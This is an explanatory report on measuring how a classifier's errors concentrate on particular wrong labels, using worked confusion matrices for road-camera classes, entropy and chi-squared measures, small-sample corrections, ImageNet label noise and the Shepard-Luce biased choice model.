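# Measuring bias in a classifier's errors: which wrong labels it gives, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

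## What it means for a classifier's errors to be biased

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list, called the label set. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train the network by showing it many inputs whose correct labels they know (the training data) and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those labels. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) defines single-label classification as a task in which each input belongs to exactly one class and the labels do not overlap. A task with two labels is binary, and one with more than two is multi-class.

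The network usually computes a probability for every label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives each input a "failure label": 1 if the returned label differs from the true class, 0 if they match. The average of these over a test set is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Neither number shows which wrong labels the classifier returned. A driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will probably still brake, while one that mistakes a pedestrian for an empty road may not, yet both mistakes add the same amount to the error rate. In this report, a classifier's errors are biased when they go to some wrong labels more than to others.

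### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label images from a road camera as pedestrian (P), cyclist (C), vehicle (V), sign (S) or empty road (E). Each classifier mislabels 50 of the 1,000 test images in each class.

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each label. The cell $n_{xy}$ holds the number of images of class $x$ that the classifier labeled $y$. Correct answers lie on the diagonal.

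| Classifier A, true class | P | C | V | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 950 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 13 | 950 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Vehicle | 13 | 13 | 950 | 12 | 12 |
| Sign | 13 | 13 | 12 | 950 | 12 |
| Empty road | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 950 |
| Errors in the column | 52 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

| Classifier B, true class | P | C | V | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 950 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40 |
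| Cyclist | 30 | 950 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Vehicle | 2 | 8 | 950 | 5 | 35 |
| Sign | 2 | 1 | 7 | 950 | 40 |
| Empty road | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 950 |
| Errors in the column | 39 | 18 | 33 | 35 | 125 |

(Some papers turn the matrix round. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman (2017), in *Extended Methods to Handle Classification Biases*, put the true classes in the columns, so it pays to check before reading anything off.)

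Both classifiers label 4,750 of 5,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Breaking accuracy down by class does not tell them apart, because it is 95% for every class in both tables. Precision, the share of images with a given label that belong to that class, differs a little. It is 88% for B's "empty road" label and 95% for A's, which hints that B's errors collect in that label but does not show which classes they come from. For the pedestrian label, precision is misleading. It is 96% for B and 95% for A, even though B labels 30 cyclists as pedestrians and A only 13.

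The quantity that separates A from B is the wrong-label distribution. To get it, take one row, drop the diagonal cell, and divide what remains by the number of errors in that row:

$$w_x(y) = \frac{n_{xy}}{n_x - n_{xx}}, \qquad y \neq x,$$

where $n_x$ is the number of test images of class $x$. For pedestrians, A's distribution is 26% cyclist, 26% vehicle, 24% sign and 24% empty road. B's is 8%, 6%, 6% and 80%.

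### Concentration, attraction and association

Three questions about such tables are easy to run together.

A classifier's errors on one class may concentrate on one label, which can be checked from a single row. B labels 40 of its 50 misclassified pedestrians "empty road" and 30 of its 50 misclassified cyclists "pedestrian". Error concentration is how far a wrong-label distribution departs from an even spread, or from another baseline that the analyst states, and it can be measured in several ways.

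Label attraction occurs when one label collects errors from many classes. The columns show this: "Empty road" receives 125 of B's 250 errors, from all four of the other classes, but only 48 of A's. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) uses a very simple method to look for label attraction. The model assigns occupation codes to images; 11 common occupations account for 70% of the images, and 329 others make up the rest. To find the codes that the model favours, the reviewers list the incorrect labels and sort them by frequency.

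Column totals need to be interpreted with care because they depend on the mix of classes in the test set. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman point out that a change in class proportions alters error rates that are divided by the number of times a label was returned, but not those divided by the size of the true class. If the test set held 100 cyclists instead of 1,000, the same classifier B, with the same error rates for each true class, would mislabel 3 of them as pedestrians, and the errors in the pedestrian column would fall from 39 to 12.

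Class association means that the wrong label depends on the kind of input, where "kind" can mean the true class, some attribute of the input, or the source of an unfamiliar input. In B's table, the wrong label depends heavily on the true class. Errors on pedestrians, vehicles and signs are mostly "empty road", while errors on cyclists are mostly "pedestrian". A small dependence on the true class is unavoidable, even for A, because a pedestrian can't be wrongly labelled "pedestrian".

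A classifier's errors can also depend on an attribute of the input, such as a person's gender. In *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes*, Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues (2024) construct two models that guess occupations from pictures and are equally accurate on doctors. One makes similar mistakes on men and women, while the other labels women doctors as nurses and men doctors as surgeons. Accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups do not distinguish the two models.

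A classifier's errors can be biased in one sense but not in another. Suppose a classifier mislabels pedestrians only as cyclists, cyclists only as vehicles, vehicles only as signs, signs only as empty road, and empty road only as pedestrians, 50 times each. In the confusion matrix, the errors in each row (true class) all fall on one wrong label, but every column (predicted label) receives 50 errors, so no label attracts more than its share. Another classifier's errors on doctors might divide equally between "nurse" and "surgeon". That row looks fairly balanced, but splitting it by gender could show that all the misclassified women received one label and all the misclassified men the other.

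### Inputs unlike the training data

The 5,000 test images are in-distribution inputs, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training data. In use, a classifier also receives out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which fall into two groups that need different treatment.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the label set still applies, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the image can still be assigned to a training category. In their example of a classifier for apes and bears, an ape of a breed absent from the training data still has a correct label, but a meerkat or a house number has none. "Shifted input" and "novel-class input" are plainer names for the two cases.

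When an input is shifted, the relation between picture and label stays the same, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) expresses as an unchanged conditional distribution of labels given inputs. It also argues that differences within one type of shift matter, since one family of shifted inputs may need noise removal and another retraining. Someone testing A and B would therefore do well to keep results for the fog images and the night images in separate tables.

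Whether an input is novel depends on the label set. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system for which "bicycle" is an unknown concept, and contrasts it with familiar categories at night. A and B have a cyclist label, so a person riding a bicycle is not novel to them. The paper treats the two kinds of shift as independent axes, so an input can move along both, as a deer at night does. The deer counts as a novel-class input because no label fits it.

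An error on a shifted input is still just a wrong label. If a classifier labels a blurred image of a pedestrian "pedestrian", the label is correct, however odd the picture. Jaeger and colleagues criticise research on OOD detection for usually scoring methods on whether they flag an input as an outlier, regardless of whether the classifier mislabelled it.

With novel-class inputs the meaning changes. Give A and B 1,000 images of animals on the road:

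| Label given to 1,000 animal images | P | C | V | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Classifier B | 60 | 90 | 120 | 30 | 700 |

Every label is wrong for the deer, including "empty road", because a road with a deer on it is not empty. The deer's row in the confusion matrix therefore has no diagonal entry. Even before testing, we know that both classifiers will have a 100% error rate, as would any classifier that must always give a label. The classifier should abstain, meaning that it gives no label; Yang and colleagues write that the model "should not make any prediction". If it cannot abstain, we can measure only how often it gives each wrong label. The baseline also changes, because an even spread is 20% for each of the five wrong labels, compared with 25% for each of the four wrong labels possible for a pedestrian.

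The two tables for B also differ. "Empty road" comes first in both, but "pedestrian" is second among the errors on test images and fourth among the labels B gives to animals. An analyst therefore has to test B on animals to learn how it labels them.

### Other uses of the word "bias"

Researchers usually use "misclassification bias" to mean the distortion that wrong labels cause in a later statistical analysis, rather than bias in the errors themselves. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, demonstrate this distortion with Perspective, a tool that classifies online comments as toxic or not. Perspective was 92% accurate on 448,000 news-site comments that people had also rated by hand, but it was disproportionately likely to mislabel comments as toxic if they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. A regression using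 Perspective's labels showed a small negative effect of "likes" on toxicity, while one using the human ratings showed no detectable effect.

That task is binary, so a toxic comment can receive only one wrong label. The statistical bias still arises, even though the errors cannot favor one wrong label over another.

The two subjects overlap when someone uses a classifier to count things. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman describe this problem for ecologists who estimate animal numbers from images. If the software often labels species X as species Y, growth in X will look like growth in Y. B has the same problem. Its count of empty roads is 1,075 when the true number is 1,000, and if the number of cyclists doubled, its count of pedestrians would rise by 30 even if the number of pedestrians stayed the same. A makes just as many errors on the same test set, but they nearly cancel, so its counts are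 off by at most 2.

"Bias" can also mean a gap in accuracy between groups. Tian and colleagues use it roughly this way, for disparate outcomes between related classes, and use "confusion" for pairs that a model mixes up. One of their real-world examples is that face-recognition services from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged gender more often for darker-skinned women. An accuracy gap reflects how often a classifier is wrong about each group, and it can shrink even as the wrong labels become more stereotyped. In the comparison by Albuquerque and colleagues, the model with stereotyped mistakes is more accurate on biologists than the other model, but it mislabels women biologists as teachers and men as scientists or bankers.

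"Bias" is also the name of a type of parameter in a network. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* chapter introduces it with a formula for house prices, which adds a weight times the floor area, a weight times the age, and a constant $b$, the bias (also called the offset or intercept). A network full of such parameters may spread its errors as evenly as A does. However, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that these constants tend to dominate a network's output as inputs become less like the training data, so they are one candidate explanation for a pile-up like B's 700 animals.

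Statisticians divide error into bias and variance. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI developer Anthropic describes bias as "consistent but wrong" and variance as inconsistent. Consistency across repeated attempts is different from concentration in a few labels, though concentration can produce consistency. *Candidate Labeling for Crowd Learning* (2018) simulated people guessing at labels. An unbalanced distribution of guesses concentrated the mistakes in a few labels and made them similar each time the simulation ran, while a uniform distribution gave results that differed from run to run. But a classifier might give a particular photograph the same wrong label every time and still, over many photographs, spread its errors evenly across labels.

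### Why concentration is not yet a fault

Error concentration describes how a classifier's errors are distributed and doesn't by itself imply a fault, since it may only reflect that some classes look alike. A cyclist is a person, and the bicycle can be hard to see at a distance, so we would expect a classifier's errors on cyclists to favour "pedestrian". An even spread of errors is a convenient baseline for arithmetic, but there is no general reason to expect it of a good classifier.

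A classifier with more concentrated errors can be more or less dangerous than one whose errors are spread out. B looks clearly worse on pedestrians, labelling 40 in every thousand "empty road" against A's 12. On cyclists B looks slightly better, labelling 10 in every thousand "empty road" against A's 12, because most of its errors go to "pedestrian", a label that should also make a car slow down. We can't call either pattern a fault without knowing how harmful each mistake is, which the confusion matrix does not show.

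## Measuring how the errors on one class spread over the wrong labels

B labels most of the pedestrians it gets wrong "empty road", while A's errors spread almost evenly over the wrong labels. To compare such rows across many classes and classifiers, we need a number that measures how concentrated the errors in each row are. The observed share $w_i(j)$ is an estimate of $q(j \mid i)$, the probability that a classifier gives an image of class $i$ the label $j$, given that its label is wrong. This estimate is much less accurate when the row has five errors than when it has thousands.

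### Measures for a single row

The simplest measure is the largest share of the errors that goes to any one wrong label, which is 80% for B's pedestrians and 26% for A's. It is easy to explain, but it ignores how the remaining errors are spread over the other wrong labels.

Entropy takes the whole row into account:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} q(j \mid i)\,\log_2 q(j \mid i).$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when every error falls on one label and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when the errors spread evenly over all $K$ possible wrong labels. A pedestrian has four possible wrong labels, so the maximum is 2 bits. B's row has an entropy of 1.04 bits, with 0.26 from "empty road" and 0.78 from the three rarer labels. Dividing by the maximum gives a normalised entropy of 0.52. Normalising makes it easier to compare rows from label sets of different sizes.

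Entropy in bits is hard for most people to interpret, so van Son (1994), in *A Method to Quantify the Error Distribution in Confusion Matrices*, a study of how listeners identify speech sounds, converts it into an effective number of categories, $2^{H}$. This is the number of equally common labels that would have the same entropy. For pedestrians, B has 2.05 effective wrong labels and A has 4.00. To show what the error rate leaves out, van Son constructed several confusion matrices for twelve Dutch vowels, all with a third of the answers wrong. The effective number of wrong labels is 11 when the errors spread evenly over the other eleven vowels, and about 2.7 when they lean towards three of them.

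The collision probability is the chance that two errors drawn independently from the row have the same label:

$$C_i = \sum_{j \neq i} q(j \mid i)^2.$$

It is 0.65 for B's pedestrians, against 0.25 for an even spread over four labels.

These measures do not always agree. The last column below is a row whose errors divide equally between two labels.

| Measure | A, pedestrians | B, pedestrians | Half and half |
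|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of wrong labels | 4.00 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Collision probability | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The half-and-half row is slightly more concentrated than B's when measured by entropy, but B's is clearly more concentrated when measured by largest share or collision probability. The measures disagree because rare labels add a lot to the entropy. The ten errors that B scatters over three labels contribute three quarters of its 1.04 bits. An analyst worried about one dangerous label will usually learn more from the largest share or the collision probability.

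All of these calculations leave out the diagonal cell because including it would mix the error rate into the entropy. If a classifier mislabels a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class, the entropy of the full row, correct answers included, is $h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon H_i$, where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of the split between right and wrong answers. For pedestrians this is 0.39 bits for A and 0.34 for B, which makes the two classifiers look nearly alike. In *The Relation Between the Error Distribution and the Error Rate*, van Son (1995) subtracts $h(\varepsilon)$, divides by $\varepsilon$ to recover $H_i$, and describes the resulting measure as largely independent of the error rate.

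### The choice of baseline

Entropy and collision probability implicitly compare a row with an even spread. To compare it with any other baseline $b(j)$, we can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i} q(j \mid i)\,\log_2 \frac{q(j \mid i)}{b(j)},$$

which is 0 only when the row matches the baseline. With an even baseline it equals $\log_2 K - H_i$, or 0.96 bits for B's pedestrians, so it adds nothing to the entropy.

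The chi-squared statistic measures the evidence for a departure. It compares the number of errors $n_j$ on each label with the number the baseline predicts for a row of $n$ errors:

$$X^2 = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{(n_j - n\,b(j))^2}{n\,b(j)}.$$

An even baseline predicts 12.5 errors on each label, and B's row gives a statistic of 80.7. With four labels there are 3 degrees of freedom, so the statistic would exceed 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time, and would reach 80.7 less than once in $10^{16}$ times. But the statistic is a poor measure of how large the bias is, because it grows with the number of errors. The same shares with 500 errors would give 807, although the errors would be no more concentrated.

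Now suppose the training data contain seven images of empty road for every image of a cyclist, and vehicles and signs are as rare as cyclists. A classifier may reasonably predict the common class more often when its confidence is low. If errors follow class frequency, we expect 70% of the errors on pedestrians to be "empty road" and 10% to be each of the other three wrong labels. If errors instead follow resemblance, we might expect, say, 60% to be "cyclist", 20% "vehicle", 10% "sign" and 10% "empty road".

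| Baseline (C, V, S, E) | A: divergence (bits) | A: chi-squared | B: divergence (bits) | B: chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 25, 25, 25, 25% | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 80.7 |
| Class frequency: 10, 10, 10, 70% | 0.65 | 50.5 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Resemblance: 60, 20, 10, 10% | 0.39 | 30.1 | 2.02 | 273.2 |

If the baseline is class frequency, the conclusion reverses, and A's row is unusual while B's is not. Both rows differ from a baseline based on resemblance, B's by much more. Calling a classifier's errors "concentrated" therefore means little without stating the baseline. A baseline can also explain a pattern of errors without making it safe. B's mistakes on pedestrians are just as dangerous even though empty roads were common in its training data.

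Resemblance is the most natural baseline and the hardest to pin down. Arino and Kikuta (2018), in *ClassSim*, estimate the similarity of two classes from how often trained classifiers confuse them, averaging the two directions:

$$\text{ClassSim}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i} + \frac{n_{ji}}{n_j}\right).$$

They tried it on 11,803 web images in 16 classes. The class most similar to "city" was "buildings", whereas under an older method based on simple image features such as colour it was "ocean".

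If we compute the similarities from B's own errors, pedestrians resemble empty road (0.0225) more than cyclists (0.017), and the baseline includes the bias we want to detect. We should therefore take the similarities from other classifiers or from human judgements. Some evidence suggests that quite different models confuse the same classes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave language models that accept images a choice of four labels per picture. When the wrong options came from the confusion matrix of a separate image classifier, EVA-02, accuracy was 10–15% lower than with random wrong options. EVA-02's errors are therefore a plausible guide to which classes are hard to tell apart in general. But they could also reflect faults that the models share, and a baseline built from them would then hide those faults.

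### Rows with few errors

In practice, many rows contain few errors. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, has been the usual test for image classifiers since 2012. Its validation set, which researchers use for testing, has 50 images per class, so a classifier with 90% accuracy averages about five errors per class.

Suppose we test a classifier on only 100 pedestrians and it makes five errors, four of them "empty road" and one "cyclist". The largest share is 80%, the same as B's. The entropy is 0.72 bits and the effective number of wrong labels is 1.65, so the row looks even more concentrated than B's.

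An uneven spread is much weaker evidence of bias when it comes from only a few errors. If a classifier's errors really were spread evenly over four labels, then in rows of five errors the largest share would average about 50%, and the entropy would average 1.46 bits instead of 2. Putting observed shares straight into the entropy formula (the "plug-in" estimate) understates the spread on average, because random unevenness can only pull the estimate below the maximum. The estimate is also too low on average for less even distributions, because entropy is a concave function, so the average entropy of noisy shares is lower than the entropy of their average.

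Mutual information, which measures how much the returned label reveals about the true class, has the opposite error. Leijon, Henter and Dahlquist (2016) explain in *Bayesian Analysis of Phoneme Confusion Matrices* that the usual calculation overestimates it unless the number of test items is very large, because random unevenness within the rows is counted as information. Researchers have often dealt with this by adding up several listeners' matrices first, but Leijon and colleagues show that pooling introduces a bias of its own. Pooling could mislead with classifiers too. If one classifier labels all the pedestrians it gets wrong "sign" and another labels all of its own "vehicle", their combined row shows errors split between the two labels, though neither classifier splits its errors.

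The Miller–Madow correction, a standard one for entropy estimates, adds $(m-1)/(2n \ln 2)$ bits, where $n$ is the number of errors and $m$ is the number of wrong labels that occur at least once. It raises the entropy of B's 50 pedestrian errors by 0.04 bits to 1.08, and that of the five-error row by 0.14 bits to 0.87. The correction is usually too small for rows with so few errors, because $m$ excludes labels that happen not to occur. For the perfectly even classifier with five errors, it raises the average entropy from 1.46 bits to only about 1.76.

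The collision probability has a cleaner fix. Instead of squaring the shares, count the pairs of errors that have the same label and divide by the number of pairs:

$$\hat{C}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} n_j(n_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

This estimate is right on average, but noisy, for any row with at least two errors. It is 0.65 for B and 0.60 for the five-error row.

Normalised entropy is misleadingly low when there are few errors and many labels. Five errors have an entropy of at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, but an ImageNet class has 999 possible wrong labels, so the maximum entropy used to normalise is 9.96 bits. The normalised entropy can't exceed 0.23 even if all five errors fall on different labels.

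Leijon and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. They treat each row as draws from fixed but unknown probabilities, start from a prior distribution over those probabilities, and update it with the counts. In simulations, the method gave satisfactory estimates even with very few test items per speech sound. For a row of errors, a convenient prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which covers all sets of shares that add up to one. A Dirichlet prior with parameter $\alpha$ works like $\alpha$ imaginary errors on each label, so the posterior mean for label $j$ is

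$$\frac{n_j + \alpha}{n + K\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the posterior mean of the "empty road" share is 76% for B, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 86%. For the five-error row, the mean is 56% and the interval is 24% to 84%, which includes the 25% expected from an even spread. The prior matters more as the label set grows. On ImageNet, $\alpha = 1$ would mix 999 imaginary errors with five real ones, so the result would be close to an even spread whatever the real errors were. A much smaller $\alpha$, such as $1/K$, avoids this.

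Another option is the bootstrap, which draws new test sets at random with replacement from the existing one and recomputes the measure each time. It works tolerably with 50 errors: the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 bits for B's entropy, and a bootstrap should give something similar. With five errors it fails, because no resampled row can contain a label that the original row lacks, and about a third of the resampled rows would contain only "empty road" errors and so have zero entropy. If the test images are frames from a few videos, the bootstrap should resample whole videos, since neighbouring frames tend to produce the same mistake.

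For short rows, an exact test is safer than the chi-squared approximation. Five errors can fall on four labels in $4^5 = 1{,}024$ sequences, all equally likely under an even baseline. In 64 of them, at least four errors have the same label, so a row with four errors on one label and one on another has a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme) of 0.0625. The chi-squared statistic for that row is 8.6, with an approximate p-value of 0.035. At the usual 5% threshold, only the approximation would indicate a bias. An analyst who had named "empty road" as the suspected label before the test could count only the 16 sequences in which it receives at least four errors, for a p-value of 0.016.

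### Testing many rows

At the 5% threshold, testing 1,000 classes would produce about 50 false alarms even if no class departed from the baseline. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of rows. With five rows, the threshold becomes 1%, which corresponds to a chi-squared value of 11.3. All of B's rows exceed this, with values from 22.0 (empty road) to 82.3 (signs). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the rows it flags. Leijon and colleagues point out an additional problem with comparing individual cells: counts within a row depend on each other, since a response that goes to one label can't go to another.

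On ImageNet the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.00005, but against an even baseline, three errors out of five on one label are enough to meet it. Since some ImageNet classes look very much alike, a test of this kind mostly confirms what was already known. A better baseline would help more here than more errors per row.

### Single numbers for the whole matrix

Researchers often summarise the whole confusion matrix in one number. Jurman and Furlanello (2010), in *A unifying view for performance measures in multi-class prediction*, compare two that are supposed to improve on accuracy. One is the multiclass Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between true classes and returned labels, which we can write as

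$$\text{MCC} = \frac{cS - \sum_k t_k p_k}{\sqrt{(S^2 - \sum_k p_k^2)(S^2 - \sum_k t_k^2)}}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of test images, $c$ the number of correct answers, $t_k$ the number of images in class $k$, and $p_k$ the number of times the classifier returned label $k$. A perfect classifier has a coefficient of 1.

The other number is confusion entropy. For each class, it adds up entropy terms for the errors in that class's row and column, then takes a weighted average across classes. A perfect classifier scores 0, and with three or more classes, a classifier that gets everything wrong and spreads its errors evenly scores 1.

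Neither the Matthews coefficient nor confusion entropy would reveal the problem with B. The Matthews coefficient is 0.9375 for A and 0.9377 for B. For a given test set and number of correct answers, the wrong labels affect it only through the column totals, so the classifier described earlier that mislabels each class only as the next one in the list would also get 0.9375. Confusion entropy does distinguish A (0.122) from B (0.111), but lower values are supposed to be better, so B scores better. It also depends on both the number of errors and their spread, so a classifier that spreads its errors as evenly as A but errs only 4.4% of the time would have the same confusion entropy as B.

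Jurman and Furlanello describe an extreme case in which all cells of a matrix start equal and errors are then repeatedly added to a single off-diagonal cell. Accuracy falls towards zero and the Matthews coefficient also falls, while confusion entropy improves towards its ideal value. This makes some sense, since the errors become more predictable. Leijon and colleagues observe that a listener who mixes up speech sounds consistently can at least tell them apart, and may later learn the right names. But someone choosing between road cameras would not want to reward consistent errors.

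Even so, Jurman and Furlanello report that confusion entropy had a correlation of 0.994 with a transformed version of the Matthews coefficient across 200,000 random matrices. But they drew all the off-diagonal cells of each matrix from the same range, so matrices with a few dominant wrong labels, like B's, must have been rare. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the two numbers are closely related for classifiers with concentrated errors.

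### What kinds of errors classifiers make on ImageNet

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sorts the errors of 962 models into types. Its program first removes errors that are arguably correct because the model named an overlapping class or another object in the picture. It then looks for fine-grained errors, in which the model confuses two classes from the same group of lookalikes, such as a French horn and a cornet, using 161 groups defined by hand. After that it checks, in order, for images whose main object has no ImageNet label and gets the label of something similar, for untypical examples of a class, and for labels that often occur together with the true one, such as skis for a picture of a ski mask in the mountains. The remaining errors count as unexplained failures. If an error fits several types, the program assigns it to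 the least serious one.

Unlabelled extra objects explained up to 60% of a model's errors. Fine-grained confusions accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on animals and other organisms, and up to 50% on human-made objects. These shares imply that the errors are highly concentrated. The groups of organisms contain 9.8 classes on average. If 88% of the errors on a class in a group of this size were spread evenly over the rest of the group, and the other 12% evenly over all remaining labels, the effective number of wrong labels would be about 22 out of 999.

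Peychev and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy predicts its mix of error types well. But these types are too coarse to show whether pairs like A and B, which are equally accurate but make different mistakes, are rare in practice. Two models could have identical shares of fine-grained errors while one labels all its misclassified terriers as a single other breed and the other spreads them over ten.

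For one model, the program's sorting can be compared with human experts' earlier explanations of 378 errors. The program left 62 of these errors unexplained and agreed with the experts on 73% of the rest. Peychev and colleagues, who were judging their own program, thought the experts were clearly right in only 32 of the disagreements.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images deserve more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The images in this last group are novel-class inputs in a test set that is supposed to be in-distribution. Earlier relabelling projects had found multiple labels on only 11% to 22% of images. Some of the answers that Peychev and colleagues (2023) counted as model errors would therefore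 probably be correct under the new labels.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to check classifiers' apparent errors. ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images. Of those, 28% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one family misclassify, 61% have a wrong label, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.

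Even these figures depend on who does the relabelling. With an older set of corrected labels, the 61% becomes 69%, and the two sets agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right.

### How wrong labels imitate concentration

ImageNet's wrong labels tend to occur where class names are confusing or classes look alike. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, trace many of them to how the dataset was built. Its makers collected images from the web by class name, then asked paid workers only whether the named object was present, without suggesting alternatives. If the wrong labels were scattered at random instead, they would add errors to every column and make a classifier look less biased than it is.

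The class "tiger cat" is a good example. Its definition is a cat with a striped coat, but it overlaps with "tabby cat" and contains many photographs of actual tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the training images of this class:

| Label from OpenCLIP | Share of "tiger cat" images |
|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 6.9% |
| Tabby cat | 57.2% |
| Tiger | 23.8% |
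| Other | 12.1% |

Going by the dataset's labels, OpenCLIP gets 93.1% of the "tiger cat" images wrong, and 87% of those errors go to "tiger" and "tabby". But most of the images it labels "tiger" probably do show tigers, and a model can hardly be expected to tell a tabby from a tiger cat. If we excuse both kinds of error, only 12.1% of the images still count as wrong, and their predicted labels are not listed in the table. Similarly, OpenCLIP labels 44.6% of "laptop" images "notebook", a concentrated error that merging the two classes would remove.

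A small amount of such noise is enough to make A look like B. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 test images labeled "pedestrian" show an empty road, because the pedestrian had just left the frame. A correctly labels 38 of them "empty road", and these are counted as errors. With A's genuine errors on the other 960 images included, the row has about 13 errors on "cyclist", 13 on "vehicle", 12 on "sign" and 50 on "empty road". The share of "empty road" rises from 24% to 57%, and the chi-squared statistic against an even spread rises from 0.1 to about 48. No correction for small samples would catch this, and a larger test set with the same proportion of wrong labels would make the false result more significant.

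The distortion grows as classifiers improve. A classifier that mislabels 1% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, would appear to make about 50 errors on the same thousand images, roughly 85% of them "empty road".

Checking the labels of the apparent errors removes most of this effect, but it can miss wrong answers that the test counted as correct. These can occur when a classifier has learned the same labelling mistakes from its training data. The results of Volkov and colleagues are consistent with this. On single-label images whose original label was wrong, EVA-02, the most accurate model overall in their tests, gave the right answer 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the general-purpose language model GPT-5.4. An analyst should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that the test counted as correct.

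## Telling labels that attract errors from classes that look alike

"Empty road" accounts for 125 of B's 250 errors, against the 50 we would see if the errors were spread evenly over the five labels. B may favour the label and return it whenever the evidence is weak. Or the other classes may look like empty road, since a distant pedestrian takes up few pixels in a picture that is otherwise road. The column total can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing errors in both directions helps. If two classes merely look alike, we would expect B to confuse them about equally often each way, but it labels 40 pedestrians "empty road" and only 5 empty roads "pedestrian".

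A rough calculation suggests that both explanations are partly right. B confuses empty road with another class 175 times, counting both directions. If each pair's errors were split evenly between its two labels, "empty road" would receive about 87. So about half of the 75 errors above an even share would remain if B had no preference, and the other half come from the uneven split within pairs.

### The biased choice model

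The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce developed a model in the 1950s and 1960s for this same problem in people, who confuse letters or sounds partly because they are similar and partly because they like some answers more than others. It gives each label $j$ a bias $b_j$ and each pair of classes a similarity $s_{ij}$:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{b_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_k b_k\, s_{ik}}, \qquad s_{ij} = s_{ji}, \quad s_{ii} = 1.$$

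Here $p(j \mid i)$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ gets the label $j$, where $j$ can equal $i$. Similarity must be symmetric, so any difference between the two directions has to come from the biases. Only the ratios between biases matter, because doubling every bias leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To estimate the two quantities for a pair, compare each kind of error with the correct answers in the same row. The sums cancel:

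$$\frac{p(j \mid i)}{p(i \mid i)} = \frac{b_j}{b_i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad \frac{p(i \mid j)}{p(j \mid j)} = \frac{b_i}{b_j}\, s_{ij}.$$

Multiplying these removes the biases, and dividing one by the other removes the similarity. With counts in place of probabilities,

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{ij}\, n_{ji}}{n_{ii}\, n_{jj}}}, \qquad \frac{b_j}{b_i} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{ij}\, n_{jj}}{n_{ji}\, n_{ii}}}.$$

B's diagonal cells are all 950, so the bias ratio is the square root of the ratio of the two error counts. For pedestrians and empty road, the bias ratio is $\sqrt{40/5}$, about 2.8, and the similarity is $\sqrt{40 \times 5}/950$, about 0.015.

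| Class $i$, class $j$ | $i$ labelled $j$ | $j$ labelled $i$ | Bias ratio $b_j/b_i$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, empty road | 40 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.015 |
| Cyclist, empty road | 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.007 |
| Vehicle, empty road | 35 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.024 |
| Sign, empty road | 40 | 25 | 1.3 | 0.033 |
| Cyclist, pedestrian | 30 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.012 |

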